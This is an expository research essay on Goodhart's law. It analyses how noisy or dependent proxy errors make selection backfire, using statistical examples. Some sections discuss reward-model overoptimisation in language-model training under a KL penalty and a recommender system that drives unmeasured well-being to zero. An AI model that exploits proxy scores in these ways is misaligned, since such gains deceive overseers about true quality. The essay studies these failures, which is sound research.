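Suppose that the yield follows V = x exactly up to x = 8, or 140 kg per hectare. Above that dose the fertiliser poisons the soil and the yield drops to −10. If the tested doses follow a normal distribution, the chance that a given plot receives more than 140 kg is less than one in a trillion, so even a million plots would almost certainly include none above that dose.

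In this case, a flexible model doesn't prevent the error. The fitted curve shows no curvature, which is correct for every dose tested. It predicts a yield of about 20 at x = 20, with a standard error of 2.8 after 10,000 plots and 0.28 after a million. The prediction is still wrong by 30, despite a suitable model and plenty of data.

A Bayesian could allow for a break by giving this particular one, say, a 10% probability and otherwise expecting the straight line to continue. The expected yield at x = 20 is then 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−10) = 17. Testing more plots at ordinary doses changes neither the probability nor the expected yield, because those plots would give the same results with or without the break.

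*AISC team report*, a 2023 write-up from the research programme AI Safety Camp, similarly argues that an AI agent's best actions usually lie away from regions where the designers have a lot of data about the true value. The agent therefore has to rely heavily on its prior assumptions about how reliable the proxy is.

A defender of the sparse-data view can still call the possible break an error term, but it no longer behaves like the error in ordinary regression. In the independent normal model, a correction learned from ordinary candidates also holds for the tallest ones. But the farmer can't learn how much to subtract at 200 kg from ordinary plots, however many there are. The farmer needs either a test at that dose or some knowledge of what fertiliser does to soil.

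## Whether independent noise alone can make the true value fall

With some error distributions, independent error alone can make the average true value fall as the score rises. This doesn't happen in the independent normal model, where the average true value keeps rising however high the score goes, so people tend to read a reversal as a sign that something besides luck is at work. Even when independent error does cause a reversal, it can't push the average true value of the selected options below the baseline.

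### Errors that never cause a reversal

A probability density is log-concave if the graph of its logarithm never bends upward. The normal distribution is log-concave because that graph is a downward-opening parabola. *Log-Concavity and Strong Log-Concavity* (Saumard and Wellner, 2014) gives the logistic and Laplace distributions as further examples. All log-concave distributions are light-tailed.

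If the error is independent and log-concave, E[V | U = u] never falls as u rises. Bradley Efron proved this in 1965 for cases where the true value is also log-concave. Saumard and Wellner (2017), in *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on ℝ²*, point out that only the error needs to be log-concave, so the true value can have almost any distribution, including one with several humps or heavy tails.

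Let a and b be two possible true values, with b the larger. An option that scores u had an error of u − b if its true value is b, and u − a if its true value is a. If f is the density of the error, seeing the score multiplies the odds of b over a by f(u − b)/f(u − a). With a standard normal error, a = 0 and b = 2, this factor is about 400 at a score of 4 and about 3,000 at a score of 5. When f is log-concave, the factor never falls as u rises, for any such a and b. A higher score then moves probability from lower true values to higher ones, so the average true value can't fall.

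Log-concavity is also the weakest condition on the error that gives this guarantee for every goal. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) studied signals of hidden quality, such as profits as a sign of a manager's effort. Milgrom proved that a higher signal is better news, whatever one believed beforehand, exactly when the factor rises with the signal. If an additive error isn't log-concave, the factor sometimes falls as the signal rises. There is then always a goal with just two possible values for which some higher score means a lower average true value.

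Even with a log-concave error, the average true value may stop rising. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyse a true value equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, with an exponential error. Once the selection threshold passes 1, raising it further does not change the average true value. This average levels off at 0.90 when the average error is 0.1, and at 0.58, not far above the baseline of 0.5, when the average error is 1. They call this a weak Goodhart's law because further selection is useless but harmless.

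### An occasional bad measurement

Suppose the coach stops relying on height and gives candidates a skill test that a machine scores on the same scale as V. True value follows a standard normal distribution. When the machine works properly, which is 99% of the time, its error is also standard normal. The other 1% of the time it malfunctions, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 10. Malfunctions are as common for good players as for bad ones, so the error is independent of the true value.

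When the machine works, a candidate who scores u is worth u/2 on average. When it malfunctions, the same score is worth only u/101. The overall average depends on how many of the candidates with that score had a working machine:

| Test score (u) | Share scored by a working machine | Average true value | Average true value if the machine always worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
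| 4 | 93% | 1.87 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 61% | 1.53 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 9% | 0.34 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 0.01% | 0.08 | 4.0 |

A score of 6 from a working machine takes a very rare combination of ability and luck, but a malfunctioning machine gives a score above 6 more than a quarter of the time. So although malfunctions are rare, they account for nearly all the highest scores.

Every candidate faces the same 1% risk of a malfunction, and the error has the same distribution for all of them, so nothing about the test changes at a score of 5. A plot of true value against score would still look like a change in regime, with a nearly straight line up to about 4, a break near 5 and almost no relation after that.

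The reversal also appears when the coach picks the top scorer. The chosen player's true value averages 1.05 when the coach tests 10 candidates, 1.27 with 100 and 0.24 with 1,000.

The error's density here has a narrow peak on top of a very wide base, so it isn't log-concave. A score of 4 favours a true value of 2 over a true value of 0 by a factor of about 108, but a score of 6 favours it by a factor of only 1.5. The error is still light-tailed, so a reversal doesn't require heavy tails. The average true value starts to climb again at a score of about 7.5, but by only about 0.01 per point. It doesn't regain its earlier peak of 1.90 until a score of about 192, which is too rare for any coach to see.

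### Errors with heavy tails

If the error is heavy-tailed enough, the average true value never recovers. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a rule that accepts every option scoring at least t. They prove that E[V | U ≥ t] returns to the baseline as t grows, provided that three conditions hold besides independence:

- The true value has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. When two independent errors of this kind add up to something huge, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it. Log-normal and power-law errors qualify.
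- Very high true values are much rarer than very large errors. As t grows, the chance that V exceeds t must shrink faster than the chance that X exceeds t, by a factor that grows faster than t itself.

For example, suppose the chance that the error exceeds t is 1/t³ for large t. To pass a threshold of t, an option with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least t, while an option with a true value of 2 needs only t − 2. The better option is 1.95 times as likely to pass at a threshold of 10, 1.06 times as likely at 100, and 1.006 times as likely at 1,000. The advantage of 2 hardly matters when both options need an error of about 1,000. With a standard normal error, by contrast, the better option would be about 80 million times as likely to pass at a threshold of 10.

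The proof divides the options that pass into four groups. Options with very low true values are rare and need larger errors than the others to pass. Options with ordinary true values have nearly the same chance of passing, so the average true value of those that pass stays close to the baseline. Options that combine a fairly large true value with a fairly large error are rare because the error is subexponential. The third condition makes options with true values close to or above t too rare to matter.

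This last group explains why the third condition is so strict. If the chance that V exceeds t is 1/t⁵, the average true value returns to the baseline. If it is 1/t^3.5, very high true values are still rarer than very large errors, but each one adds about t to the total. The average true value then grows without limit, even though nearly every option that passes does so by luck.

The theorem covers only the limit, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated the whole curve for a true value between 0 and 1 with a power-law error. As selection gets stronger, the average true value first rises, then drops sharply and finally returns to its level without selection. During the drop, score and true value become negatively correlated among the top options. This happens because power-law errors that pass a high threshold tend to exceed it by a wide margin. When the density of the error falls as 1/x^3.5, errors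 that exceed x average about 1.67x. Among options that score above 10, those with a true value of 0 therefore have an average score of 16.7, while those with a true value of 1 average only 16.0.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a strong Goodhart's law, because further selection now harms the goal. In the 2025 classification by outcome, "strong" means something worse, a fall to the goal's minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also tried a log-normal error, and in their numerical results the true value rose again after its fall, though they warned that these numbers might be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, it couldn't last, because Kwa and colleagues' theorem applies to log-normal errors.

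The result depends on how heavy the error's tail is compared with the true value's. When both follow power laws and the true value has the heavier tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation between score and true value among the top options approaches 1, so the highest scorers are the best options. If error and true value have the same distribution, then by symmetry an option's true value is on average half its score, whether the tails are heavy or light. With normal distributions, a typical high score is about half true value and half error, whereas with heavy tails, about half of the high scores are nearly all true value and the rest are nearly all error.

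Kwa and colleagues also prove a converse for light tails. Suppose the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, as it does for a normal or bounded error, and the true value has a finite mean but no upper limit. Then E[V | U > t] grows without limit as the threshold t rises. The malfunctioning test meets these conditions, so the eventual recovery is guaranteed, but the theorem doesn't rule out a fall at the scores a coach would see.

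### What "catastrophic" means

Kwa and colleagues call a return to the baseline "catastrophic Goodhart" because strong selection then does no better than no selection. One reader objected that an outcome as good as the starting point is hardly a catastrophe, and worried that an AI company could find the result reassuring. Kwa and colleagues replied that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model completely losing one skill while learning another. They added that the starting point may itself be bad. Alignment training that leaves a model no better aligned than before has failed.

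Their main results concern a common way of training language models, in which developers train a model to score highly under a reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different outputs have changed. Developers hope that a model close to the original will keep producing outputs that the reward model scores accurately.

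With a heavy-tailed reward, a model can raise its average score a lot while staying close to the original model. Suppose that the original model's outputs exceed a score of t with probability 1/t³, so that only one in a trillion scores above 10,000. A new model produces such outputs once in every thousand attempts and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.02, compared with about 0.19 for choosing the better of two outputs. If the true value is light-tailed, a change this small can't raise its average by much, so nearly all of the increase in score is error.

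The theorem shows only that such models exist. Kwa and colleagues note that ordinary training with a fixed penalty may well find a different solution, in which the true value improves.

### Outliers and top performers

Statisticians had studied a similar effect decades earlier because they wanted to keep one wild measurement from ruining an estimate. If a bathroom scale says that someone weighs 900 kg, a sensible person ignores the reading and keeps their earlier belief. Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling*, trace the idea to Bruno de Finetti, who observed in 1961 that a Bayesian analysis can behave this way. In 1973 Philip Dawid worked out conditions under which the analysis rejects an outlier entirely when the unknown quantity shifts the measurements up or down. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) lists Dawid's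 paper and a 1979 paper by Anthony O'Hagan among the first works in this field, which has since moved on to more complex models.

In this dispute, the score corresponds to the measurement, the true value V to the unknown quantity, and the spread of true values among all the options to the prior belief. If large errors are common enough compared with extreme true values, a sufficiently high score stops being informative, and the best estimate of V returns to the baseline. Statisticians consider this a virtue because it protects an estimate from bad data. But someone who selects the highest-scoring options is then relying on the least informative scores.

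In management research, Denrell and Liu (2012) argued in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* that the people and firms with the best results may not be the most able. Past some point, a better result can be a sign of lower ability, because extreme results depend more on luck than moderately good ones do.

*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) extended the argument to the survival of firms. In its simulation, each of 50 firms has either high skill (1) or low skill (0), with equal probability. A firm's performance is its skill plus luck, which is drawn once and stays fixed. In every period, new firms replace the worst-performing 10%. With normally distributed luck, the share of highly skilled firms keeps rising. With luck from a heavy-tailed distribution (a t-distribution with one degree of freedom), the share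 rises at first and then falls back toward 50%. In that case, firms that have survived 100 periods are less likely to be highly skilled than firms that have survived 20.

A long-lived firm must have extremely high performance, which is weak evidence of skill when luck is heavy-tailed. Among firms that perform above 1, 67% are highly skilled, but the share is 53% above 10 and 50.3% above 100. Denrell and colleagues prove that the share returns to 50% as the threshold rises exactly when luck is long-tailed. Luck is long-tailed if a value large enough to pass a very high threshold is almost certain to pass a slightly higher one too.

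If firms instead draw new luck in every period, the share of highly skilled firms rises continually, even with the same heavy-tailed distribution, because survivors have passed many independent tests rather than one extreme test. The coach could likewise give every candidate several tests and drop the lowest scorers each time. This works because the machine's errors on one test are unrelated to those on the next, so it wouldn't help if the same candidate set off the same malfunction every time.

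### Why selection can't do worse than the baseline

Independent error can undo all the benefit of selection, but it can't make the result worse than no selection. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* leaves the proof as an exercise, and its technical sequel, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, provides it.

Take all the options with a particular error, x. Because error is independent of true value, the average true value among these options is the baseline. To reach a score of t, an option in this group needs a true value of at least t − x. Removing the options that fall short removes the lowest true values in the group, which can only raise the group's average or leave it unchanged. The same is true for every other value of x. The options that pass the threshold are a mixture of these groups, so their average can't be below the baseline either:

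E[V | U ≥ t] ≥ E[V].

The argument holds however heavy the tails are, and for any rule under which a higher score never lowers an option's chance of selection. Among options with the same error, such a rule favours higher true values, so it can't reduce the group's average. Best-of-n is a rule of this kind, because an option wins only if the other n − 1 options score lower, which becomes more likely as its own score rises. The average true value of the pick is therefore at least the baseline for every n.

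The proof also works when the noise isn't added to the true value. The noise must be independent of the true value, and the proxy must never fall when the true value rises and the noise stays the same. Under these conditions, selecting on a score that uses different units or levels off at the top can't do worse than the baseline either.

However, the guarantee doesn't cover a rule that selects candidates with one particular score. Suppose the scoring machine is accurate 99% of the time and adds exactly 10 points the rest of the time. Almost every candidate who scores exactly 8 then has a true value of −2 and received the extra points. Candidates who score 8 or more are still slightly better than average. A check for a fall below the baseline should therefore average over many repetitions the true value of the options that selection would choose, rather than use a narrow band of scores.

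### What a reversal can and can't prove

Independent error can cause a reversal, so a reversal alone doesn't prove that a separate mechanism is at work. The reversals in the scoring machine and Garrabrant's circular boundary have different causes, but their curves are too similar to tell apart. In both, the average true value peaks at a score of about 4 and then falls most or all of the way to the baseline.

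A fall below the baseline is much stronger evidence. In the earlier population where a few options combined very high scores with very low true values, the highest-scoring of 10,000 options was worth far less than the baseline on average. Independent error could not produce that result, however heavy its tails, so either the error depends on the true value or some options score higher because they are worse.

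This also explains why *Constructing Goodhart* found it so hard to build a model in which optimising for a noisy version of the goal is worse than doing nothing. No such model exists if selection is the only process and the noise is independent.

However, an average true value that doesn't fall below the baseline is compatible with either explanation. With the circular boundary centred on the origin, for example, the true value falls exactly to the baseline, although the cause isn't independent noise.

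Kwa and Thomas consider extremal Goodhart more important, but they assumed that error and true value are independent, so their model could not produce results worse than the baseline. To get such results, they would have had to assume a particular dependence between the two, and they couldn't think of a simple way to do that.

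## Errors that depend on the true value

If every difference between proxy and goal counts as noise, even ranking players by shirt number is a regressional failure, because a weak player who wears 99 has a very large error.

The view that extremal Goodhart is just regressional Goodhart in the tail therefore needs a narrower definition of noise. The definition could require that the error be independent of the true value or, more weakly, that the error average zero at every true value, so that the measure is unbiased for good and bad options alike. Without either requirement, the view is true of every proxy, so it predicts nothing about any of them.

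### Independence and units

Requiring the error to be independent of the true value is too strict if taken literally, because whether a score meets the requirement depends on its units. A score of U = 2V ranks every option perfectly, yet its error, X = V, depends completely on the true value. The same problem affects the joint normal distribution, which Garrabrant used as the pure case of regressional Goodhart. If the score and true value have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, the error has a correlation of −0.32 with the true value. Dividing the score by 0.8 makes it equal to the true value plus an independent error, whose standard deviation is 0.75 times that of the true value. A fair version of the requirement would allow this kind of rescaling.

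In the comments under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, one of its authors defended treating error as independent of true quality, as a rough model of how people rate plans for making AI safe. Some features, such as a solution to a real problem, raise a plan's rating because they make the plan better. Others, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone, raise the rating without improving the plan. If the two kinds of feature occur independently and their effects add up, the error in the rating is independent of the plan's quality. But the assumption fails if people with weak plans put more effort into the tone.

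### Errors that average zero

Suppose the coach's scoring machine is accurate for 99% of candidates, whose true values follow a standard normal distribution. The other 1% are terrible players worth −10. The machine can't track their movements, so it scores half of them 20 points too high and the other half 20 points too low. The error averages zero at every true value, so the terrible players' average score is −10, their true value.

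Yet of the candidates who score 5 or more, over 99.99% are worth −10. The player with the top score is worth 0.97 on average when the coach tests 10 candidates, −2.42 with 100 and −9.91 with 1,000, compared with −0.1 for a random candidate. Errors of +20 and −20 cancel in an average, but of the players with these errors, the coach picks only those who received +20.

Requiring error to be unbiased is a much weaker restriction than requiring it to be independent, because independent error can never take selection below the baseline and unbiased error can. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* illustrates this with an exercise in which the error is unbiased but the average true value of the selected options falls without limit as the threshold rises. In the solution, true values follow a Laplace distribution, which has an exponential tail on each side of zero. Options with a positive true value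 have no error. An option with a negative true value v has an error of either v² − v or −(v² − v), with equal probability, so half of these options score v². For example, an option worth −10 has an even chance of scoring 100. An option with a positive true value scores 100 only if it is worth 100, which is far rarer. The average true value of the selected options is 0.67 at a threshold of 1, −1.3 at 4, −6 at 25 and −11 at 100.

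In both examples, the errors are larger for worse options, but strong selection can still make the outcome worse when errors have the same typical size everywhere. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a case where the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, yet strong selection drives the goal toward minus infinity. This happens because the error has a heavier tail at some values of the goal than at others, and selection favours the values where the tail is heaviest.

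In a small example, half the candidates are worth 1 and half are worth −1. For the good ones, the machine adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability, so they score 0 or 2. It scores the poor ones correctly 99% of the time and otherwise adds or subtracts 10, again with equal probability. The error has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups. But the top score is 9, which one candidate in 400 gets, and all of those candidates are worth −1.

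Such cases can't arise if a better option is always at least as likely as a worse one to reach any given score. Selecting everything above a threshold then can't do worse than the baseline. Independent error satisfies this condition, and so does a score of U = 2V. If the condition fails for some pair of true values, selecting from a population of just those two kinds of option would do worse than the baseline at some threshold, so this is the weakest condition that rules out such cases for every mix of options.

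### When more accurate scores make selection worse

In another comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the commenter asks whether selection is safe if the error is unbiased and light-tailed at every true value, and proposes a counterexample. The true value is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The commenter guesses that the average true value of the selected options tends to 0 as the threshold rises.

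The limit is 1. At very high thresholds, nearly all the options that pass have true values between −1 and 1 and a huge error. Among these, an option with a true value near 1 needs a slightly smaller error to pass, which makes it far more likely to pass when errors are normally distributed. At a threshold of 100, an option worth 1 is tens of billions of times as likely to pass as an option worth 0.

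The comment's main point survives the correction. The table compares its example with the independent case, where every option has an error with a variance of 4:

| Score threshold | Average true value, errors only between −1 and 1 | Average true value, errors for every option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 2.09 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 4.05 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 20.0 |

The scores in the first case are more accurate, since the best and worst options have no error. This helps at a threshold of 1 but hurts at every higher threshold in the table. When every option has errors, some of the best options are also lucky, and they beat equally lucky mediocre options. In the first case, the best options can't be lucky, so they lose to mediocre options that are. The gain from selection then has an upper limit of 1 instead of growing without limit, and over part of the range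 it falls as the threshold rises. Results that show light-tailed error to be safe therefore require the error to be independent of the true value, even when the error has no bias.

### Normal and heavy-tailed cases

Majka and El-Mhamdi study dependent errors more systematically in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They distinguish four outcomes. In "no Goodhart", the goal rises to its maximum and stays positively correlated with the score among the remaining options. In the benign case, the goal still rises to its maximum. In the weak case, the average goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the strong case, the goal falls to its minimum.

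These definitions describe the limit, which may be far beyond any selection people can carry out. For the machine that misjudges terrible players, the limit is "no Goodhart" because everyone who scores above 10 has an accurate score, but fewer than one candidate in 10²³ scores that high.

For their first case, Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that goal and error are jointly normal with means of 0, and allow them to be correlated. They write G for the goal, M for the proxy and m for the threshold. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, then for large m

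E[G | M > m] ≈ m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The denominator is the variance of the proxy, so it is always positive. The numerator, a + c, is the covariance between proxy and goal. The average goal can therefore fall as the threshold rises only if proxy and goal were negatively correlated from the start, in which case nobody would have chosen the proxy. The paper rules this out by assuming that the goal varies more than the error. Dependence between the error and the goal changes the slope of the line, but the line stays straight. Dependence can even make high scores understate the goal. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = −1.5, an option that scores 10 is worth 12.5 on average.

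The second case has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when the goal is lower. The goal G follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0. The chance that the error exceeds x, for an option whose goal value is g, is

exp(−g((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)) for x ≥ η,

where η is the smallest possible error and b now sets how light the tail is. Averaged over all options, the chance of an error above x is (η/x)^(b−1), a power law. The average goal among options with an error above x is also (η/x)^(b−1), so options with very large errors are nearly worthless. At high thresholds, almost every selected option has a very large error, and the goal falls to its minimum.

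Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter, the opposite of what happens with independent error. With η = 1, the average goal at a threshold of 100 is about 1/10,000 if b = 3 and about 1/100,000,000 if b = 5. This comparison uses the same threshold for both tails, but fewer options reach it when the tail is lighter. If we instead keep the same fraction of options, the difference disappears once selection is strong enough. Keeping the top one in 100 million gives an average goal of about 1/100,000,000 for either value of b. With weaker selection, the lighter tail does less damage. Keeping the top one in 10,000 gives an average goal of about 1/10,000 if b = 3 but about 4 if b = 5, because more than a third of the selected options then have a truly high goal. The damage comes from the link between large errors and low goals, and the weight of the tail mainly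 affects how strong selection must be before it appears.

This weakens a conclusion that Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw from these results in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, which argues for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. They take the results to suggest that the outcome depends mainly on whether the error or the goal has the thicker tail. But the machine that misjudges terrible players never makes an error above 20, so its error has a thinner tail than the goal, and the best of 1,000 candidates is still worth −9.91. Conversely, a heavy-tailed error does no harm if the largest errors always fall on the best options. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing which options have the large errors as well as how large the errors get.

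*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training language models with a reward model and a KL penalty. In theory, this training multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/λ), where r is its reward and λ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the reward equals true quality, average quality can only improve. If the reward also has a spurious part, the result depends on how that part varies with quality.

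The formula also shows that, as the penalty weakens, average quality changes in proportion to the covariance between reward and quality *among the outputs the model currently produces*. If reward and quality are jointly normal, this covariance stays the same however far training goes. With other distributions, it can start positive and become negative as poor outputs with inflated rewards become common, and average quality then begins to fall.

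An error on a bad output can also do harm without giving it the top score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a case where a bad output starts out more likely than the best one and has a reward above the model's initial average but below the best output's. Training can then stall near the bad output and improve slowly. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it selects the best output whenever the draw includes it.

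### Goods that share a budget

Chance or an unreliable measurement produces the errors in the examples so far, but neither is involved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In that paper, a person cares about several goods that all draw on limited resources, and an AI system receives a proxy that includes only some of them.

Their main example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100, because users' attention and screen space are limited. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement, so the proxy is the sum of those two.

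Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of ad revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being. It then raises the two measured goods together, and no good can fall below zero:

| Ad revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | −14 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 | −12.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
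| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 | −7.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | −2 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0 |

True value rises at first, peaks when all four goods are equal, and ends below its starting point. The cause is what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity, the true value that a good adds per unit of the shared budget. At the start, ad revenue adds seven times as much per unit of budget as diversity does. At the peak they add the same amount, and after that, moving more of the budget to ad revenue lowers true value.

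The last column shows that the size of the error can be a poor guide to the outcome. The proxy score is furthest from the true value at the start, when raising it works well, and equal to the true value at the end, where the outcome is worst. The true value falls when the error rises by more than the score. From start to finish, the error rises by 14 and the score by 12.1, so the true value falls by 1.9.

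Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every good missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level. The resulting loss can be small, and in the table it is only 1.9 units. They also prove that, whichever goods the proxy includes, the true value can fall arbitrarily far if any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable and the missing goods can fall far enough. If the system must leave the missing goods at their starting levels, the error stays constant and every gain in score is an equal gain in true value.

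In the model, every good uses up some of the budget, so conflict is unavoidable once the budget runs out. But in practice, some goods support each other. A healthier community might attract more users and therefore more ad revenue, so pushing for revenue could also improve well-being.

### Which label fits

The correlated normal case is purely regressional, because one straight line describes it at every score. The machine that misjudges terrible players meets the definitions of both regressional and extremal Goodhart. Its top scorers have an error of +20, and its scores are accurate up to about 4 but badly wrong at 10. But the fault also affects low scores, since half the terrible players score −30. A coach could discover it by testing players already known to be terrible, without looking at top scorers. The heavy-tailed case of Majka and El-Mhamdi also meets both definitions, and there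 too a single rule links error to true value throughout.

The shared budget involves no luck, so it is regressional only if every difference between score and true value counts as error. It fits extremal Goodhart better, and specifically model insufficiency. The same formula holds from start to finish, but someone who saw only the first few steps would think that a higher score always meant a better outcome. (The system changes the world here, which isn't selection in the strict sense. The same numbers would apply to a designer choosing among ready-made systems that each use the whole budget, much as in Garrabrant's example with a circular boundary.)

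Garrabrant's advice for regressional cases is to keep choosing the option with the highest score, but here that leads the coach to pick the worst players available. A defender of the tail view can still count unbiased error as noise, and so call the misjudged players a regressional failure, but then the advice doesn't hold for all regressional cases. Keeping the advice requires a stricter definition of noise, under which these failures are not regressional.

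## Whether a different cause at the extremes is a new mechanism

A comment under Garrabrant's essay gives two explanations for why Robert Wadlow, who was 2.72 m tall, would have struggled at basketball. The first is his pituitary disorder. The second is that the human body is not suited to such an extreme height, and only this explanation makes height itself the problem.

### Two readings of the same data

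One reading is that the relation between height and ability changes at great heights. The other is that height has two causes, ordinary growth and the disorder, and each has its own constant relation to ability. The disorder is too rare to matter among ordinary candidates, but selecting for height makes it more common among those chosen.

Suppose one person in 100,000 has the disorder, and let h be height in standard deviations above the average. Among everyone else, h follows a standard normal distribution, and average ability at height h is h/2. Among people with the disorder, h is normally distributed with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and average ability at height h is h/2 − 5.

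| Height (h) | Share with the disorder | Average ability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04% | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 1.93 |
| 5 | 54% | −0.21 |
| 6 | 99.5% | −1.98 |
| 7 | over 99.99% | −1.50 |

In both groups, each extra standard deviation of height adds half a point of ability. Yet the overall average drops by more than two points between heights of 4 and 5, because the mix of people changes. Someone who knows only heights and abilities could describe the same population as having a single relation that breaks down above 4, and would get every probability right. (The scoring machine that malfunctioned at random also mixed two sources of high scores, but its malfunctions were unrelated to ability. The disorder lowers ability, so here selection can end far below the baseline.)

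The translation also works in reverse. If a relation breaks at a height of 5, we can attribute all heights below 5 to one cause and all heights above 5 to another. We therefore can't tell from the joint distribution of proxy and goal which reading is right, however much data we have.

If abilities within each group have a standard deviation of about 1, the abilities of people of height 5 form two clusters, near 2.5 and −2.5. These clusters suggest two kinds of people, but a single cause could also produce them if great height disables some bodies and spares others.

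### Knowing the causes

The two-causes reading makes predictions about people a coach would never select. In the example, 31% of people with the disorder have a height below 3, and they are already 5 points worse than expected for their height. A doctor who could diagnose the disorder could check this, and whether very tall people without it still follow the ordinary line.

Shawn Bradley, who played in the NBA from 1993 to 2005, is one such person. He is 2.29 m tall, 8.6 standard deviations above the average for American men, and has no known medical condition. In *Common DNA Variants Accurately Rank an Individual of Extreme Height*, Sexton, Ebbert and colleagues (2018) added up the small effects of 2,910 common genetic variants associated with height. His total was the highest of 1,021 people and 4.2 standard deviations above the average. This suggests that an extreme combination of ordinary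 causes contributed to his height.

But the evidence is limited. The variants predicted that Bradley would be about 1 cm taller than average, and he is 52 cm taller. His career is also poor evidence that height keeps helping, because people know of him through basketball. He is 43 cm shorter than Wadlow, so his case can't show what a height of 2.72 m would do to someone without the disorder.

Relatives provide a better test of whether the causes change. *Common Variants Show Predicted Polygenic Effects on Height in the Tails* (Chan, Holmen and colleagues, 2011) examined 21,365 pairs of Norwegian siblings, whose heights had a correlation of 0.47. If the same causes operate at every height, the siblings of very tall and very short people should be about equally far from the average. Siblings of the tallest 0.25% were on average 1.29 standard deviations above the mean, but siblings of the shortest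 0.25% were only 0.97 below it. A straight line with that correlation would predict about 1.45 at both ends. Among people who were less extreme but still in the outer 1.5%, the siblings' averages were 1.11 above and 1.05 below, too close to tell apart.

Genetic data gave a similar result. Common variants explained the heights of the tallest people as well as expected, but explained the heights of the shortest less well. Some other cause, such as rare genes with large effects or something in the environment, seems to matter more among the shortest 0.25%. The study found no such change among the tallest people, as far out as it looked, which counts against assuming that every relation breaks down at extreme values.

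Siblings can also help identify the cause. *Striking Departures from Polygenic Architecture in the Tails of Complex Traits* explains that if many small genetic effects make someone extreme, their siblings tend to be fairly extreme too. If a new mutation is responsible, the siblings resemble the general population. If a rare inherited gene is responsible, each sibling tends to be either similarly extreme or ordinary.

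Even knowing everyone who has the disorder might not settle Wadlow's case, because the disorder could harm ability directly or only by making people so tall. John Rogan, the second-tallest person on record at 2.67 m, also had gigantism and couldn't walk, which fits both possibilities. If nobody reaches such heights without a disorder, observation alone can't tell us which is right. We would also need to know how able a person would be if they grew to 2.72 m without the disorder, or if they had it but treatment kept them at an ordinary height.

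How the coach should choose depends on the answer. If the disorder causes the damage directly, the coach should screen for it and then pick the tallest remaining candidate. If height causes the damage, screening is not enough, and the coach should also set an upper limit on height.

### Processes that ordinary cases don't include

In the two-causes reading, some people of ordinary height have the disorder, so a coach could in principle learn about the disorder without meeting a giant. Manheim and Garrabrant's wind example is different. Near the ground, friction slows the air, so wind speed usually rises with height. That pattern ends above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, because ground friction has little effect there.

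Calling the air above the layer a second cause of wind speed would only restate the height of the measurement. None of the readings taken at 50 m come from above the layer, so no one could have selected any that did. The wind is a better example of a separate mechanism than Wadlow because the failure requires no luck, and no rare type of case becomes more common as the height increases.

Yet a meteorologist could describe both regions with one set of equations in which friction fades with height. The relation changes only for someone using a simpler rule. Similarly, any change in regime becomes a case of model insufficiency once someone finds a fuller model. Whether "the process itself" differs therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is. The simpler rule gives wrong answers above the layer either way, so the practical problem is the same.

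The sugar example involves no second cause or new process. Some sugar helps the body and too much harms it, and this was presumably true for our ancestors too. Their diets stayed within the range where more sugar was better, but people can now eat enough to reach the range where more is worse.

### Is extrapolation a form of Goodhart's law?

Elizabeth, the commenter who objected to the sugar example, saw this as a reason not to call it Goodhart's law. Elizabeth argued that our ancestors would have benefited from a Twinkie, because a taste for sugar led them to calories, which helped them survive. The taste was an accurate proxy, but it has no upper limit, while the benefit eventually turns into harm.

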